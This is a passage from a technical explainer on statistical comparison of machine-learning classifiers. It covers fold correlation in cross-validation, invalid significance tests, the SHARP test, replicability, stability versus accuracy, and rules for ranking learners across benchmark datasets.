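Dietterich compared the tests on three tasks, using a decision-tree learner and a nearest-neighbour learner, and deliberately worsened one learner until the two were equally accurate. The ordinary t-test on ten folds produced false positives at up to twice the intended rate. McNemar's test and the 5×2 test kept to the intended rate but had little power, so they often missed real differences. On letter-recognition data, they detected a gap of about ten percentage points only about a third of the time.

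### How often researchers use an invalid test

Statisticians have known about fold dependence for decades, but most published comparisons still ignore it. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for studies from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation. They found 1,875 that compared the performance of models. More than half of these did not clearly report any test or confidence interval. In 210, a test on fold results was described well enough to assess, and 204 of those used a test that assumes the results are independent, most often the paired t-test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The share using such tests did not fall over time, and it was no lower in journals with stricter policies. The conclusions of these 204 studies are not necessarily wrong,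 because a large difference may still be significant under a valid test.

To measure false positives, the same researchers drew samples of 100 to 2,000 examples from four large datasets of handwritten digits, brain scans, forest cover and metabolic pathways. They made two copies of each sample and independently shuffled the labels of the same proportion of examples in each. They then trained the same learner separately on each copy and used the two models to predict the original labels. The models have the same expected performance, so any significant difference between them is a false positive. Varying the dataset, sample size, amount of noise and method of tuning gave 420 scenarios.

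With one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test gave false positives 19% of the time on average. The rate was 77% with 30 repeats and approached 100% as the number of repeats increased. In any finite sample, one model will do slightly better by chance. Repeating cross-validation makes the estimate of this chance difference more precise, and an ordinary test treats that precision as evidence about the population.

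For normally distributed differences, a rate of 19% corresponds to a fold correlation of about 0.13, close to the 0.10 that the corrected t-test assumes for ten folds. The paired t-test had lower rates on the forest-cover data, 13% with one run and 72% with 30 repeats. Of the four datasets, this one is the closest to a small classification table.

Testing individual examples instead of fold averages increased the false-positive rate, from 24% to 38% after one run on the metabolic data. False positives also become common again if a researcher averages the ten folds in each repeat and enters the 30 averages into the corrected t-test, because the correction does not account for how much more strongly the averages are correlated than single folds.

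The corrected t-test did much better when used as intended, but its false-positive rate was still clearly above 5% in 19% of the scenarios with repeated five-fold cross-validation and in 44% of those with repeated ten-fold. It controlled the rate under a second simulation method. The main simulation may be an unusually difficult case for this test, because the two models differ only in the noise in their training labels, and the training sets in a ten-fold run share most of that noise.

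### How the result changes with the number of folds

A researcher can also influence the result by choosing the number of folds and repeats. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, built pairs of classifiers in which neither had an inherent advantage. They trained a logistic regression on each fold, then added a random vector to its coefficients to make one classifier and subtracted the same vector to make the other. With the ordinary t-test on brain-scan data from 1,000 children, increasing the number of repeats from one to ten raised the share of significant results by an average of 49 percentage points. The corrected test was more conservative, but its results still depended on the numbers of folds and repeats.

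Not all of these significant results are false positives, because each comparison used one random vector throughout, and one of the two classifiers could really have been slightly better. Even so, whether the researcher reports a difference should not depend on the number of folds or repeats.

The same problem occurred with five ordinary classifiers, including a random forest and a support vector machine. Each pair was compared in 100 analyses, using four tests on each of 25 combinations of folds and repeats. On the children's data, no pair differed significantly in all 100 analyses. On a dataset of 444 people, some analyses gave a significant difference even though the best and worst classifiers were only two points apart.

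Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest consistently using McNemar's test or DeLong's test (which compares AUCs), because these tests' results depended less on the number of folds. But a test can be insensitive to the number of folds and still give too many false positives. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, DeLong's test had a false-positive rate of 21% after one ten-fold run on the forest-cover data.

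### The SHARP test

The corrected t-test has to assume a value for the correlation between folds because the variance of the differences and their correlation cannot be estimated separately from a single run. Zeng and colleagues propose the Split-HAlf RePeated (SHARP) test, which estimates both. On D1 it would work as follows.

1. Divide the 150 examples at random into two halves of 75.
2. Cross-validate both learners within each half, using the same folds for both. With five folds, each classifier trains on 60 examples and predicts 15.
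3. Average the fold differences within each half. This gives two numbers, which are independent because the halves have no examples in common.
4. Repeat with new random halves, for example 60 times.
5. Use the resulting 60 pairs to estimate the variance σ² of a half's average and the correlation ρ between averages from different repeats.
6. Divide the mean of all 120 averages by its estimated standard deviation, and compare the result with a normal distribution.

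The independent pairs make step 5 possible. Half the squared difference between the two averages in a pair has expectation σ². For two averages from different repeats, the expectation is σ²(1 − ρ), because they share examples. Comparing the two quantities therefore reveals ρ. In practice, the test fits σ² and ρ together by maximum likelihood, assuming normally distributed averages and no true difference between the learners. With J repeats, the variance of the overall mean is

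σ² × (1/(2J) + (J − 1)ρ/J).

As J grows, this approaches ρσ², so extra repeats alone cannot produce a significant result. SHARP obtains independent results by working with half the data, so this is consistent with Bengio and Grandvalet's proof, which covers a single K-fold run.

Zeng and colleagues compared SHARP with 12 other tests. SHARP and the 5×2 test both kept false positives near or below 5% in almost all of the 420 scenarios. To measure power, they shuffled labels in only one of the two copies, so the model trained on the clean copy should be better. SHARP with five folds detected this difference more often than any other valid test, and its power was 27.8 percentage points higher than the 5×2 t-test's. The corrected t-test was a close second and equalled SHARP under the second simulation method.

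The 95% confidence intervals from SHARP contained the true difference about 96% of the time. Intervals from the corrected t-test with five folds contained it 95% of the time on average, but this rate varied widely between scenarios. Intervals from the 5×2 test contained it almost every time because they were too wide to be informative.

These results make SHARP the best-supported choice for moderately sized datasets, although the evidence so far comes only from its designers. Half of the scenarios were regression tasks, and each dataset was used with only one learner.

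The main drawback of SHARP is that it evaluates learners trained on less than half the data. On D1, classifiers would train on 60 examples, compared with 135 in ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. If A really is better with scarce data, SHARP would overstate its advantage at 150 examples, and for another pair of learners it could favour the wrong one. Rare classes are also a problem. A class with 12 examples in D1 would have about six in each half, too few to appear in every fold of a ten-fold run. Zeng and colleagues left out the ten-class digit data at 100 examples for this reason.

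SHARP also needs 600 fits per learner, because it runs five-fold cross-validation on each of two halves of the data and repeats this 60 times. That is twice as many fits as 60 repeats of ordinary five-fold cross-validation, though each uses a smaller training set. Zeng and colleagues recommend the corrected t-test as an alternative, especially for small samples, and it is probably the better choice for a dataset as small as D1.

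### When a comparison is less stable than the learners

Another approach avoids the fold correlation by estimating the average true error of the K classifiers trained during cross-validation, rather than a learner's average accuracy over new datasets. A theorem from 2020 shows that, in large samples, researchers can treat the individual test errors as independent for this purpose if the procedure is sufficiently stable. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2026) proves that two learners can each meet this condition while the comparison between them does not.

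The condition has two ingredients. Let γ be the mean squared change in the loss on a test example when someone replaces one of the n training examples, after subtracting the average loss over the population. Let σ² be the variance of the loss across test examples, averaged over training sets. The condition is that

r = nγ/σ²

goes to zero as n grows. For a comparison, the loss is the difference between the two learners' losses. As two similar learners converge on the same predictions, this difference shrinks and so does σ². A comparison can therefore fail the condition even when γ is tiny.

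The proof covers two forms of linear regression, the Lasso and soft-thresholding. The Lasso penalises large coefficients and sets some exactly to zero. Soft-thresholding moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. Bayle and colleagues compared each method with itself at a slightly larger penalty, on well-behaved simulated data in which at least one feature had no effect. As the sample size n grows, r goes to zero for either method alone, but for the comparison it grows at least as fast as √n, so collecting more data makes the problem worse.

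A rough calculation for soft-thresholding shows why. If both versions keep a feature, their coefficients for it differ by an amount proportional to 1/n, and if both drop it, they do not differ. Replacing one training example shifts a coefficient by about 1/n, while the estimated coefficients of irrelevant features are spread over a range of about 1/√n, so the replacement pushes a coefficient across the threshold with probability about 1/√n. When it does, the difference between the two versions suddenly appears or disappears.

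In simulations with 100 to 100,000 examples, the usual variance estimate was too small for these comparisons, so the confidence intervals were too narrow. The same problem occurred when an inner cross-validation chose the Lasso penalty. It did not occur with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, or with soft-thresholding when every feature had an effect.

Bayle and colleagues make no claim about other learners, and their experiments do not include classification. Still, benchmark suites often compare similar learners, such as two settings of one learner, and a method that gives good intervals for each learner separately may not give a valid interval for their difference.

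Separate intervals for the two learners can be combined into a safe but wide interval for their difference. The researcher computes a valid 97.5% interval for each learner, [L₁, U₁] and [L₂, U₂], and uses [L₁ − U₂, U₁ − L₂] for the difference. In large samples, this contains the true difference at least 95% of the time. It excludes zero only when the two intervals do not overlap, so checking whether error bars overlap is valid with these 97.5% intervals, but it loses the precision that shared splits can provide. With binomial intervals on D1, A's lead would be 2.7 ± 13.8 points.

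### Whether a repeated experiment gives the same verdict

Two researchers can run the same test on the same dataset and reach different conclusions because they shuffled the examples differently. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, argue that a good test should make this rare. According to Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Bouckaert and Frank compared popular tests, found the 5×2 test unsatisfactory, and chose the corrected t-test.

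*Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments* (Bouckaert, 2004) defines replicability as the probability that two runs of an experiment on the same dataset agree on whether the learners differ significantly. If a run shows a significant difference with probability p, replicability is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. A researcher can estimate it by running the experiment several times and calculating the fraction of pairs that agree. If nine of ten runs show no significant difference, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, so the estimate is 80%.

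Bouckaert compared naive Bayes with the decision-tree learner C4.5 on simulated datasets of 300 examples. The datasets came from four sources, on which C4.5 was better by 0, 2.8, 5.8 and 11.3 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the lowest replicability among the four sources.

| Differences used | Test | False positives | Power at 2.8 points | Power at 5.8 points | Same verdict |
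|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random splits | Rank-sum | 15% | 28% | 48% | 67% |
| One ten-fold run | Rank-sum | 11% | 23% | 46% | 73% |
| All 100 from ten repeats | Rank-sum | 55% | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Sorted averages from ten repeats | Rank-sum | 4% | 20% | 47% | 90% |
| Sorted averages from ten repeats | t-test | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% |

With a single ten-fold run, more than a quarter of repeated experiments produced a different result on at least one source. Using all 100 differences made the results more replicable but produced false positives in more than half of the datasets.

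Bouckaert prefers the sorted averages. The researcher sorts the ten differences within each repeat, then averages the smallest difference from every repeat, the second smallest, and so on. The resulting ten averages go into an ordinary t-test. If every repeat on D1 gave the same ten differences, t would stay at 1.0 instead of rising to 3.16. Sorting removes much of the noise from shuffling but does not correct for fold correlation, so the method's low false-positive rate may not carry over to data where that correlation is stronger.

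On 27 real datasets, the sorted method with a t-test gave the same result about 95% of the time on average. Most disagreements occurred on a few datasets. When Bouckaert compared C4.5 with nearest neighbour on a breast-cancer dataset, four of ten runs showed a significant difference.

A result can be highly replicable in this sense and still fail to hold on new data. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, considers a replication that draws fresh samples from the same population. If the first experiment gives a p-value just under 0.05, the chance of another significant result in the same direction is only about 50%. For example, if the true difference equals the observed one, about half of new experiments will find a smaller difference and miss significance. For a replication probability of about 95%, Berrar recommends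 a significance threshold of 0.003 or lower.

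## Treating low variance as a merit of a learner

Two learners can have the same average accuracy over all possible training sets and still differ in how much their accuracy varies from one training set to another. A user might prefer the steadier learner, or even give up some average accuracy to get it. Whether that is sensible depends on the consequences of errors. The user also needs a way to measure steadiness, and the fold variance in a typical results table is a poor measure of it.

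### When steadiness is worth some accuracy

Most users train a classifier once. A clinic with 150 patient records gets one classifier, and if it is bad, it doesn't help that records from another 150 patients would have produced a better one. Suppose learner S produces classifiers with a mean true accuracy of 84% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, while learner U has a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the accuracies are normally distributed and the clinic cannot use a classifier below 80%, U produces an unusable classifier 16% of the time and S about once in 30,000 times.

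On the other hand, average accuracy already includes the bad draws. If every error does equal harm, the expected harm depends only on average accuracy, and U makes one fewer error per hundred patients. For Dietterich's email company, which trains a junk filter for each customer, good and bad draws would average out across customers. Low variance matters in its own right only when a bad classifier does harm beyond its extra errors, for instance because the clinic would have to abandon it.

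A user may also want the predictions themselves to be repeatable. Turney's *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* describes using decision trees to help engineers find the causes of low yield in a manufacturing process. The engineers lost confidence when new batches of data produced radically different trees, even if the trees were accurate. They could also use stability to detect changes in the process, because if random variation between batches barely changes the rules a learner produces, a large change in the rules suggests that the process has changed.

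Steady accuracy does not guarantee repeatable predictions. Two classifiers that are each 84% accurate disagree on 32% of examples if they never get the same example wrong.

Stability alone does not make a learner good, because a learner that ignores the data and always predicts the same class is perfectly stable. Turney acknowledges this and adds that strengthening any built-in preference makes a learner more stable, whether or not the preference is correct.

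In classification, lower variance can increase the error rate. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos defines the main prediction for an example as the class that a learner predicts most often across training sets. Suppose there are two classes and 60% of the trained classifiers get an example wrong. The main prediction is then wrong, so eliminating variance by always giving that prediction would raise the error on that example from 60% to 100%. When the main prediction is right, lower variance reduces the error.

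Domingos measured these effects on 30 datasets and found that the setting with lower variance often had higher error. Letting the decision-tree learner C4.5 grow deeper trees increased variance on 26 datasets, yet trees of unlimited depth had the lowest error on 14, trees of intermediate depth on ten, and single-level trees on six. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, using 21 neighbours instead of one reduced the error due to variance by 0.8 points on average but increased the error due to bias by 4.9.

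James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, separates the variance of the predictions from the variance effect, which is the change in error that the variance causes. The two had a median correlation of 0.81 on six datasets. Reducing variance thus tends to reduce error, but cross-validated accuracy already reflects that benefit, so treating low variance as a further merit would count the benefit twice.

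### Two traps in comparing fold variances

A more accurate learner can have a lower standard deviation across folds without being steadier. If one learner scores 0.95 ± 0.06 and another 0.80 ± 0.10, with 15 test examples per fold, sampling alone would produce the difference in standard deviation. The binomial standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 15), or 0.056, at 95% accuracy and √(0.80 × 0.20 / 15), or 0.103, at 80%. The learners could have these fold standard deviations even if each one's classifiers were equally good whatever the training set.

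Training instability would have to be very large to overcome this effect. If the 95% learner's true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2 points and the 80% learner's did not vary at all, their fold standard deviations would be about 6.0 and 10.3 points, so the unstable learner would still look much steadier. The two would look equally steady only if the 95% learner's true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

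Fold variance also misses any instability that the folds share, since a sample that leads to unusually poor classifiers lowers all ten scores together.

Ten scores also give a very imprecise estimate of a variance. Even if the scores were independent and normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.69 to 1.83 times the measured one. An F-test, which compares two variances by their ratio, needs a ratio of 4.03 for significance at the two-sided 5% level when each variance comes from ten scores, so one learner's fold standard deviation must be about twice the other's. The binomial variances at 80% and 95% accuracy differ by a factor of 3.4, and the test would detect even this difference only about 40% of the time.

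Real fold scores fit the test's assumptions badly. A learner with 95% accuracy gets all 15 examples right in 46% of folds, so its scores are far from normally distributed.

### Measuring training instability separately

A researcher can isolate training instability by training the learner on many training sets and testing every classifier on the same examples. An easy or hard test set raises or lowers all the scores together, so the spread between them comes mainly from training. Domingos set aside a third of each dataset for testing and drew 100 bootstrap training sets from the rest. The *BVDecompose* tool in the machine-learning package Weka puts 100 examples in a training pool by default and tests on the remainder.

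The standard deviation of these scores shows how much accuracy varies. To measure how much the predictions vary, let P_c be the share of training sets for which the learner assigns a given test example to class c. The variance defined by Kohavi and Wolpert, in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, is

½ × (1 − the sum of P_c² over all classes),

averaged over the test examples. If 60% of the classifiers put an example in one class and 40% in another, its variance is ½ × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16), or 0.24. The formula does not use the true class. OpenML includes this measure among its evaluation scores and describes it as how much the learner's guess "bounces around" between training sets.

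The sum of P_c² is the probability that two classifiers from independent training sets agree on the example, so the Kohavi–Wolpert variance is half the probability that they disagree. Kohavi and Wolpert show that estimating this variance by simply counting predictions gives a biased result. With N independent training sets, the count in effect also compares each classifier with itself, so the estimate averages only (N − 1)/N of the true variance. Comparing only pairs of different classifiers avoids this bias.

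Turney's stability measure is also the expected agreement between two classifiers trained on separate sets of examples. To estimate it on D1, a researcher would split the 150 examples at random into halves of 75, train a classifier on each half, and count how often the two classifiers agree, then repeat this with new splits and average the results. The two halves share no examples, unlike the training sets in a ten-fold run, but the result describes a learner trained on 75 examples instead of 150.

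Turney measures agreement on randomly generated examples instead of real ones, preferably with every combination of feature values equally likely. If two features are strongly correlated, one tree may use the first and another the second. The trees will then agree on almost all real examples even though their rules differ, but artificial examples that break the correlation reveal the difference. This method suits engineers who want to interpret the rules. A user who cares only about predictions should measure agreement on real examples, because many artificial ones could never occur.

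On real examples, agreement depends partly on accuracy. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of examples, while two that are each 80% accurate may agree on only 60%. Accurate learners really do give more repeatable predictions, but their high agreement is partly just another measure of their accuracy.

### How much learners differ

Baygin and colleagues avoided overlapping data by simulating 100 separate studies, each with 80 examples split equally between two classes. Five of the 20 features carried information about the class. They ran cross-validation on every study with linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes with a straight boundary, and with an unpruned decision tree. The last column of the table gives the binomial standard deviation for 80 examples at each mean accuracy.

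| Learner | Cross-validation | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between studies | Binomial standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | Ten-fold | 75.3% | 6.0 points | 4.8 points |
| Linear discriminant | Leave-one-out | 75.5% | 5.5 points | 4.8 points |
| Unpruned tree | Ten-fold | 66.0% | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Unpruned tree | Leave-one-out | 66.4% | 8.8 points | 5.3 points |

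The tree's lower accuracy explains only about half a point of its extra variation. Subtracting the binomial variance leaves a standard deviation of 2.7 to 3.6 points for the linear discriminant and 5.3 to 7.0 for the tree. This remainder comes from the effects of training, which the binomial formula omits. With 100 studies, a variance ratio of about 1.5 is significant, and the measured ratios are 1.6 for ten-fold and 2.6 for leave-one-out. The linear discriminant therefore does have lower variance, but it is also nine points more accurate, so a user would choose it anyway.

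A more accurate classifier is not always more stable. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, trained classifiers to assign one of five causes of death from interviews with relatives of the deceased. They used 6,115 deaths for training and tested every classifier on the same 1,726 deaths from Dar es Salaam. To measure instability, they retrained without each of 500 randomly chosen training examples in turn and counted how many predictions changed.

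| Learner | Accuracy | Predictions changed by removing one example |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Heavily regularised tree | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 54.2% | 15.9% |
| Decision tree | 56.8% | 0.2% |
| Small neural network | 58.1% | 15.5% |
| Logistic regression | 59.3% | 0.1% |
| Linear discriminant | 64.5% | 0.1% |

Selecting the learner with the fewest changes would favor the three least accurate. The linear discriminant is almost as stable as those three and far more accurate. Randomness inside the learners probably explains part of the large figures for boosting and the neural network. Both use random numbers to select or order training examples, so removing one example can change the whole sequence of selections even with the same seed.

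Measured stability depends as much on the size of the change to the training set as on the learner. The decision tree looked stable when Edelhertz and colleagues removed one example, but 31.7% of its predictions changed when they retrained it on bootstrap samples. The bootstrap figure is more relevant to a user who expects to collect an entirely new dataset.

Some learners can become more stable without losing accuracy. Edelhertz and colleagues also trained each learner on 500 random halves of the data and averaged the predictions. Removing one example then changed only 1.1% of the neural network's predictions and 0.3% of boosting's, and both became slightly more accurate. For the decision tree, averaging reduced the share of predictions that changed under bootstrap sampling to 12.5%, but accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.7%.

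*Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) examines six choices a researcher can make, including a tree's splitting criterion and the number of labelled examples, and finds that such choices can raise stability from under 50% to over 80%. Selecting a subset of the features, however, made the models less stable.

### Adding stability to the selection rule

Stability can also serve as a means to better accuracy. When a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest cross-validated error, luck favours some of them, and the winner tends to do worse on new data. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, try to reduce this problem by choosing the setting with the lowest value of

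cross-validated error + λ × instability.

To compute the instability of a setting, they remove one fold from the training data, retrain, and average the absolute change in loss over all examples. They repeat this for each fold and keep the largest average. They choose the weight λ by an outer cross-validation. The weight can be zero, which gives ordinary cross-validation. They also prove an upper bound on a model's expected error on new data. Among settings with equal cross-validated error, the most stable one has the lowest bound.

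They tested the method on 13 regression datasets with five-fold cross-validation. Compared with ordinary cross-validation, it reduced the mean squared error on held-out data by an average of 5.6% for sparse linear regression, which limits the number of features, and 6.8% for regression trees. On the four datasets with more features than examples, the reductions were 10.7% and 12.3%, respectively.

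The results behind these averages are mixed. For sparse regression, the error fell on four datasets, rose on five and was the same to three decimal places on the other four. For trees, it fell on nine and rose on four. If the method made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time. On the smallest dataset, with 25 examples, the trees' error rose by a third.

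The method is likely to increase error when the signal in the data is strong, because a stability penalty favours heavier regularisation, which helps when the data are noisy but suppresses real effects when they are not. Cory-Wright and Gómez prove this for a simplified case of ridge regression in large samples. In simulations with 20 examples and 20 features, the penalty reduced the error by up to 6% when the signal was weak and increased it by up to 2% when the signal was strong.

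They also tested an older rule that puts much more weight on stability. It considers only settings that use no more features, or no deeper a tree, than the ordinary choice, and picks the one with the most stable predictions. For sparse regression, it reduced instability by 27.5% but raised the error by 24.7%, and for trees, it reduced instability by 6.2% but raised the error by 27.2%.

A small stability penalty, with its weight chosen by held-out error, is therefore worth trying on noisy data with few examples. It increased average computing time about 18-fold for sparse regression and 42-fold for trees. None of the experiments involved classification, where variance affects error differently, so the gains may not carry over to classifiers.

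### Reporting accuracy and stability side by side

A comparison that treats stability as a merit should give three numbers for each learner on each dataset:

1. The cross-validated accuracy, with a margin of error that allows for fold correlation.
2. The standard deviation of accuracy over many training sets with a common test set.
3. The average agreement between pairs of those classifiers on the test examples.

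The researcher should also state the size of the training sets, how they were drawn, and whether the random seed changed. Without these details, a reader could not tell whether a tree like the one above changes 0.2% or 31.7% of its predictions. The researcher should not substitute fold variance for the second or third number.

Accuracy should decide the choice unless a bad draw would be especially harmful. In that case, stability is a reasonable tiebreaker between learners with nearly equal accuracy. A user willing to give up some accuracy for stability should decide in advance how much, and choose the steadier learner only if the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy rules out a larger loss. On D1, A's lead over B was 2.7 ± 8.8 points, using the corrected t-test. Because that interval includes a loss of 11 points from choosing B, a user willing to give up only two should not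 choose B, even if it were clearly steadier.

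## Combining datasets into a ranking

Comparing two learners over a benchmark suite produces one difference in accuracy per dataset. Each difference has a standard error, which is how much it would typically vary if someone redrew the dataset and repeated the cross-validation. To name an overall winner, a researcher has to decide how much each dataset counts, and most ranking rules don't use the standard errors. In the invented table, A leads B on the two small datasets and trails on the two large ones, and three reasonable rules each produce a different result.

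### Three verdicts on the invented table

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the standard error of each difference equals the binomial standard deviation of A's accuracy. (On D1, the corrected t-test gives a larger value, 3.9 percentage points.)

| Dataset | A minus B, in points | Standard error | Share of the plain mean's variance | Weight under precision weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
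| D1 | +2.7 | 3.0 | 56% | 1.5% |
| D2 | +2.0 | 2.4 | 36% | 2.4% |
| D3 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 7% | 12% |
| D4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1% | 84% |

A leads by 1.0 point in mean accuracy, with a standard error of 1.0 point. D1 and D2 account for about 92% of the variance of this lead, although they contain only 7% of the examples. The plain mean does not adjust for fold variance, so the noisiest datasets contribute most of the uncertainty.

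Precision weighting multiplies each difference by 1/s², where s is its standard error, then adds the products and divides by the sum of the weights. The resulting average favours B by 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.4. It has the smallest variance of any weighted average of the four differences if the true difference is the same on every dataset. If the true difference varies, the result mostly describes D4.

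Average rank produces a tie between A and B. A ranks first on D1 and D2 and second on D3 and D4, B does the reverse, and C is always third, so A and B each have an average rank of 1.5 and C has an average rank of 3.

The rules measure different things. Mean accuracy estimates A's average advantage when every dataset counts equally, and average rank reflects how often each learner beats the others. Precision weighting estimates a difference common to all the datasets. A user whose tables have a few hundred rows might reasonably care more about D1 and D2 than about D4, but the estimates from D1 and D2 are very imprecise.

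A researcher can also compromise between the plain mean and precision weighting by using the weights 1/(s² + u²), where u is the standard deviation of the true difference across datasets. With u = 1 point, A leads by 0.05 points, and with u = 3, A leads by 0.6. As u grows, the weights become equal and the lead approaches the plain mean's 1.0. The winner therefore depends on how much the researcher assumes the true difference varies across datasets.

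Four datasets are not enough to determine u. The measured differences have a sample variance of 2.6 squared points, while noise alone would produce about 4.0 on average. So the data provide no evidence that A does relatively better on small datasets, but such a pattern could easily go undetected with only four noisy differences.

### Rank tests

Ranks are useful partly because a percentage point may not mean the same thing on every dataset. Moving from 98% to 99% accuracy removes half of the errors, while moving from 60% to 61% removes one in forty. A mean also lets one unusual dataset outweigh many ordinary ones. For these reasons, Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two learners and the Friedman test for more.

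The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. With N datasets, k learners and average ranks R₁ to R_k, its statistic is

12N/(k(k + 1)) × (R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)²/4).

The Friedman statistic for A, B and C on four datasets is 6.0. If every order of the three learners were equally likely on each dataset, 90 of the 1,296 possible outcomes would give a value at least this large, so the p-value is 0.07.

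After a significant Friedman test, the Nemenyi test compares pairs. Two learners differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where q grows with the number of learners. For three learners q is 2.343 at the 5% level, so the critical difference on four datasets is 1.66. A and C are only 1.5 apart, even though A beat C on every dataset. Four datasets are simply too few for this test.

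Demšar gives a larger example, with four versions of the decision-tree learner C4.5 on 14 datasets. The default version had an average rank of 3.14, and the version with both settings tuned had 1.96. A corrected form of the Friedman test showed a significant difference among the four, but the Nemenyi test showed none between any pair, because the largest gap, 1.18, was below the critical difference of 1.25. If the researcher had planned to compare each tuned version only with the default, there would have been three comparisons instead of six. The critical difference would have been 1.16, and the version with both settings tuned would have been significantly better than the default.

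The Wilcoxon test keeps some information about the size of the differences. The researcher ranks the differences by absolute size, with the smallest given rank 1, and adds up the ranks of each learner's wins. In the invented table, B's leads of 0.3 and 0.5 points get ranks 1 and 2, and A's leads of 2.0 and 2.7 get ranks 3 and 4, so A has 7 rank points to B's 3. This difference is far from significant, and with four datasets even a result of 10 to 0 would have a p-value of 0.125.

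The Wilcoxon test favours A because it gives the most weight to the largest measured differences, and small datasets tend to produce large differences just because they are noisy. The test gives D1 four times the weight of D4, while precision weighting gives D1 about one fifty-sixth of D4's weight.

Demšar compared the Wilcoxon test, the paired t-test and the sign test by repeatedly selecting ten datasets from a collection of 40, with a controlled bias towards those on which one learner did better. In almost all cases, the Wilcoxon test found significant differences more often than the paired t-test. The sign test, which counts only wins, was much weaker than both.

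### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, originally devised for chess players, convert wins into a numerical scale. Each pair of learners plays a match on each dataset, and the one with the better score wins. If learners i and j have ratings R_i and R_j, the model gives i a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

of beating j. Software then finds the ratings under which the observed results are most likely. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning.

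Erickson and colleagues use Elo for the TabArena leaderboard, with the default random forest fixed at 1000 points. Only the winner of each match counts, so they can combine datasets that use different scores. These are AUC for two classes, log-loss (a penalty for assigning low probability to the true class) for more than two, and root-mean-squared error for regression.

When every learner has a result on every dataset and all datasets count equally, Elo gives the same order as average rank, because both orders depend only on each learner's total wins. A and B therefore tie. C has no finite rating, because it lost every match and a lower rating always fits that record better.

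evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, a tutorial for a benchmarking package, shows how far Elo can depart from a mean. In its invented example, one model scores about 0.97 on two datasets and 0.50 on five others. It has the highest mean, 0.63, but the model with the second-highest mean beats it on five of the seven datasets. Elo puts that second model first with 1312 points and the model with the highest mean third with 842.

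The tutorial also includes a real comparison of 14 pretrained models on 19 geospatial datasets. Elo and a trimmed mean produced the same ranking from fifth to twelfth place but differed on every place in the top four, where the trimmed means ranged only from 0.538 to 0.544. When the leading learners are this close, the choice of ranking rule can determine the winner.

By default, the package counts any non-zero difference as a full win, so a lead of one example on D1 would count as much as a lead of 20 points. The user can instead set a threshold below which a match is a draw. In the invented example, a threshold of 5 points turned 10 of the 42 matches into draws and lowered the leader's rating from 1312 to 1224. With one threshold for all datasets, a 1-point difference on D1 still counts the same as a 1-point difference on D4, although the D4 difference is far more precise.

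Fold variance affects Elo ratings indirectly, by moving win rates toward 50%. Suppose one learner is truly half a point better than another on every dataset. If each measured difference has a standard error of 1 point, the better learner wins 69% of matches and leads by about 140 Elo points. If the standard error is 3 points, it wins 57% and leads by about 46. The same advantage therefore produces a much smaller rating gap on small datasets, where the standard error is usually larger.

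evaluma computes Elo confidence intervals by resampling the matches within each dataset, so the intervals do not measure how the ratings would change on other datasets. In the invented example, using three random seeds instead of one narrowed the leader's 95% interval from 1151–2771 to 1217–1475, although the seven datasets stayed the same.

### More datasets or more splits

A researcher who wants to know how two learners will compare on new datasets faces two sources of uncertainty. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, separate them for a dataset chosen at random from some area of application:

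variance of the measured difference = variance of the true difference across datasets + average variance of the measurement on one dataset.

With J datasets, the variance of the mean difference is this sum divided by J. More splits can reduce only the second term, and the correlation between folds limits how far it can fall. More datasets reduce the effect of both terms on the mean, although the true differences still vary as much from one dataset to another.

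For example, suppose that both terms have a standard deviation of 2 points and that the suite has ten datasets. The mean difference then has a standard error of 0.89 points. Measuring the difference on every dataset without error would reduce the standard error to 0.63 points, and so would adding ten more datasets with the same measurement error as the first ten.

Boulesteix and colleagues also give a formula for how many datasets a study needs. Let Δ be the average difference that the researcher wants to detect and σ the standard deviation of the measured differences across datasets. For a one-sided t-test at the 5% level with 80% power,

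J ≈ (t₀.₉₅ + t₀.₈₀)² × σ²/Δ²,

where t₀.₉₅ and t₀.₈₀ are quantiles of the t-distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. Detecting a difference of 5 points with σ = 10 takes about 27 datasets. Detecting a difference of 1 point with σ = 5 takes about 156.

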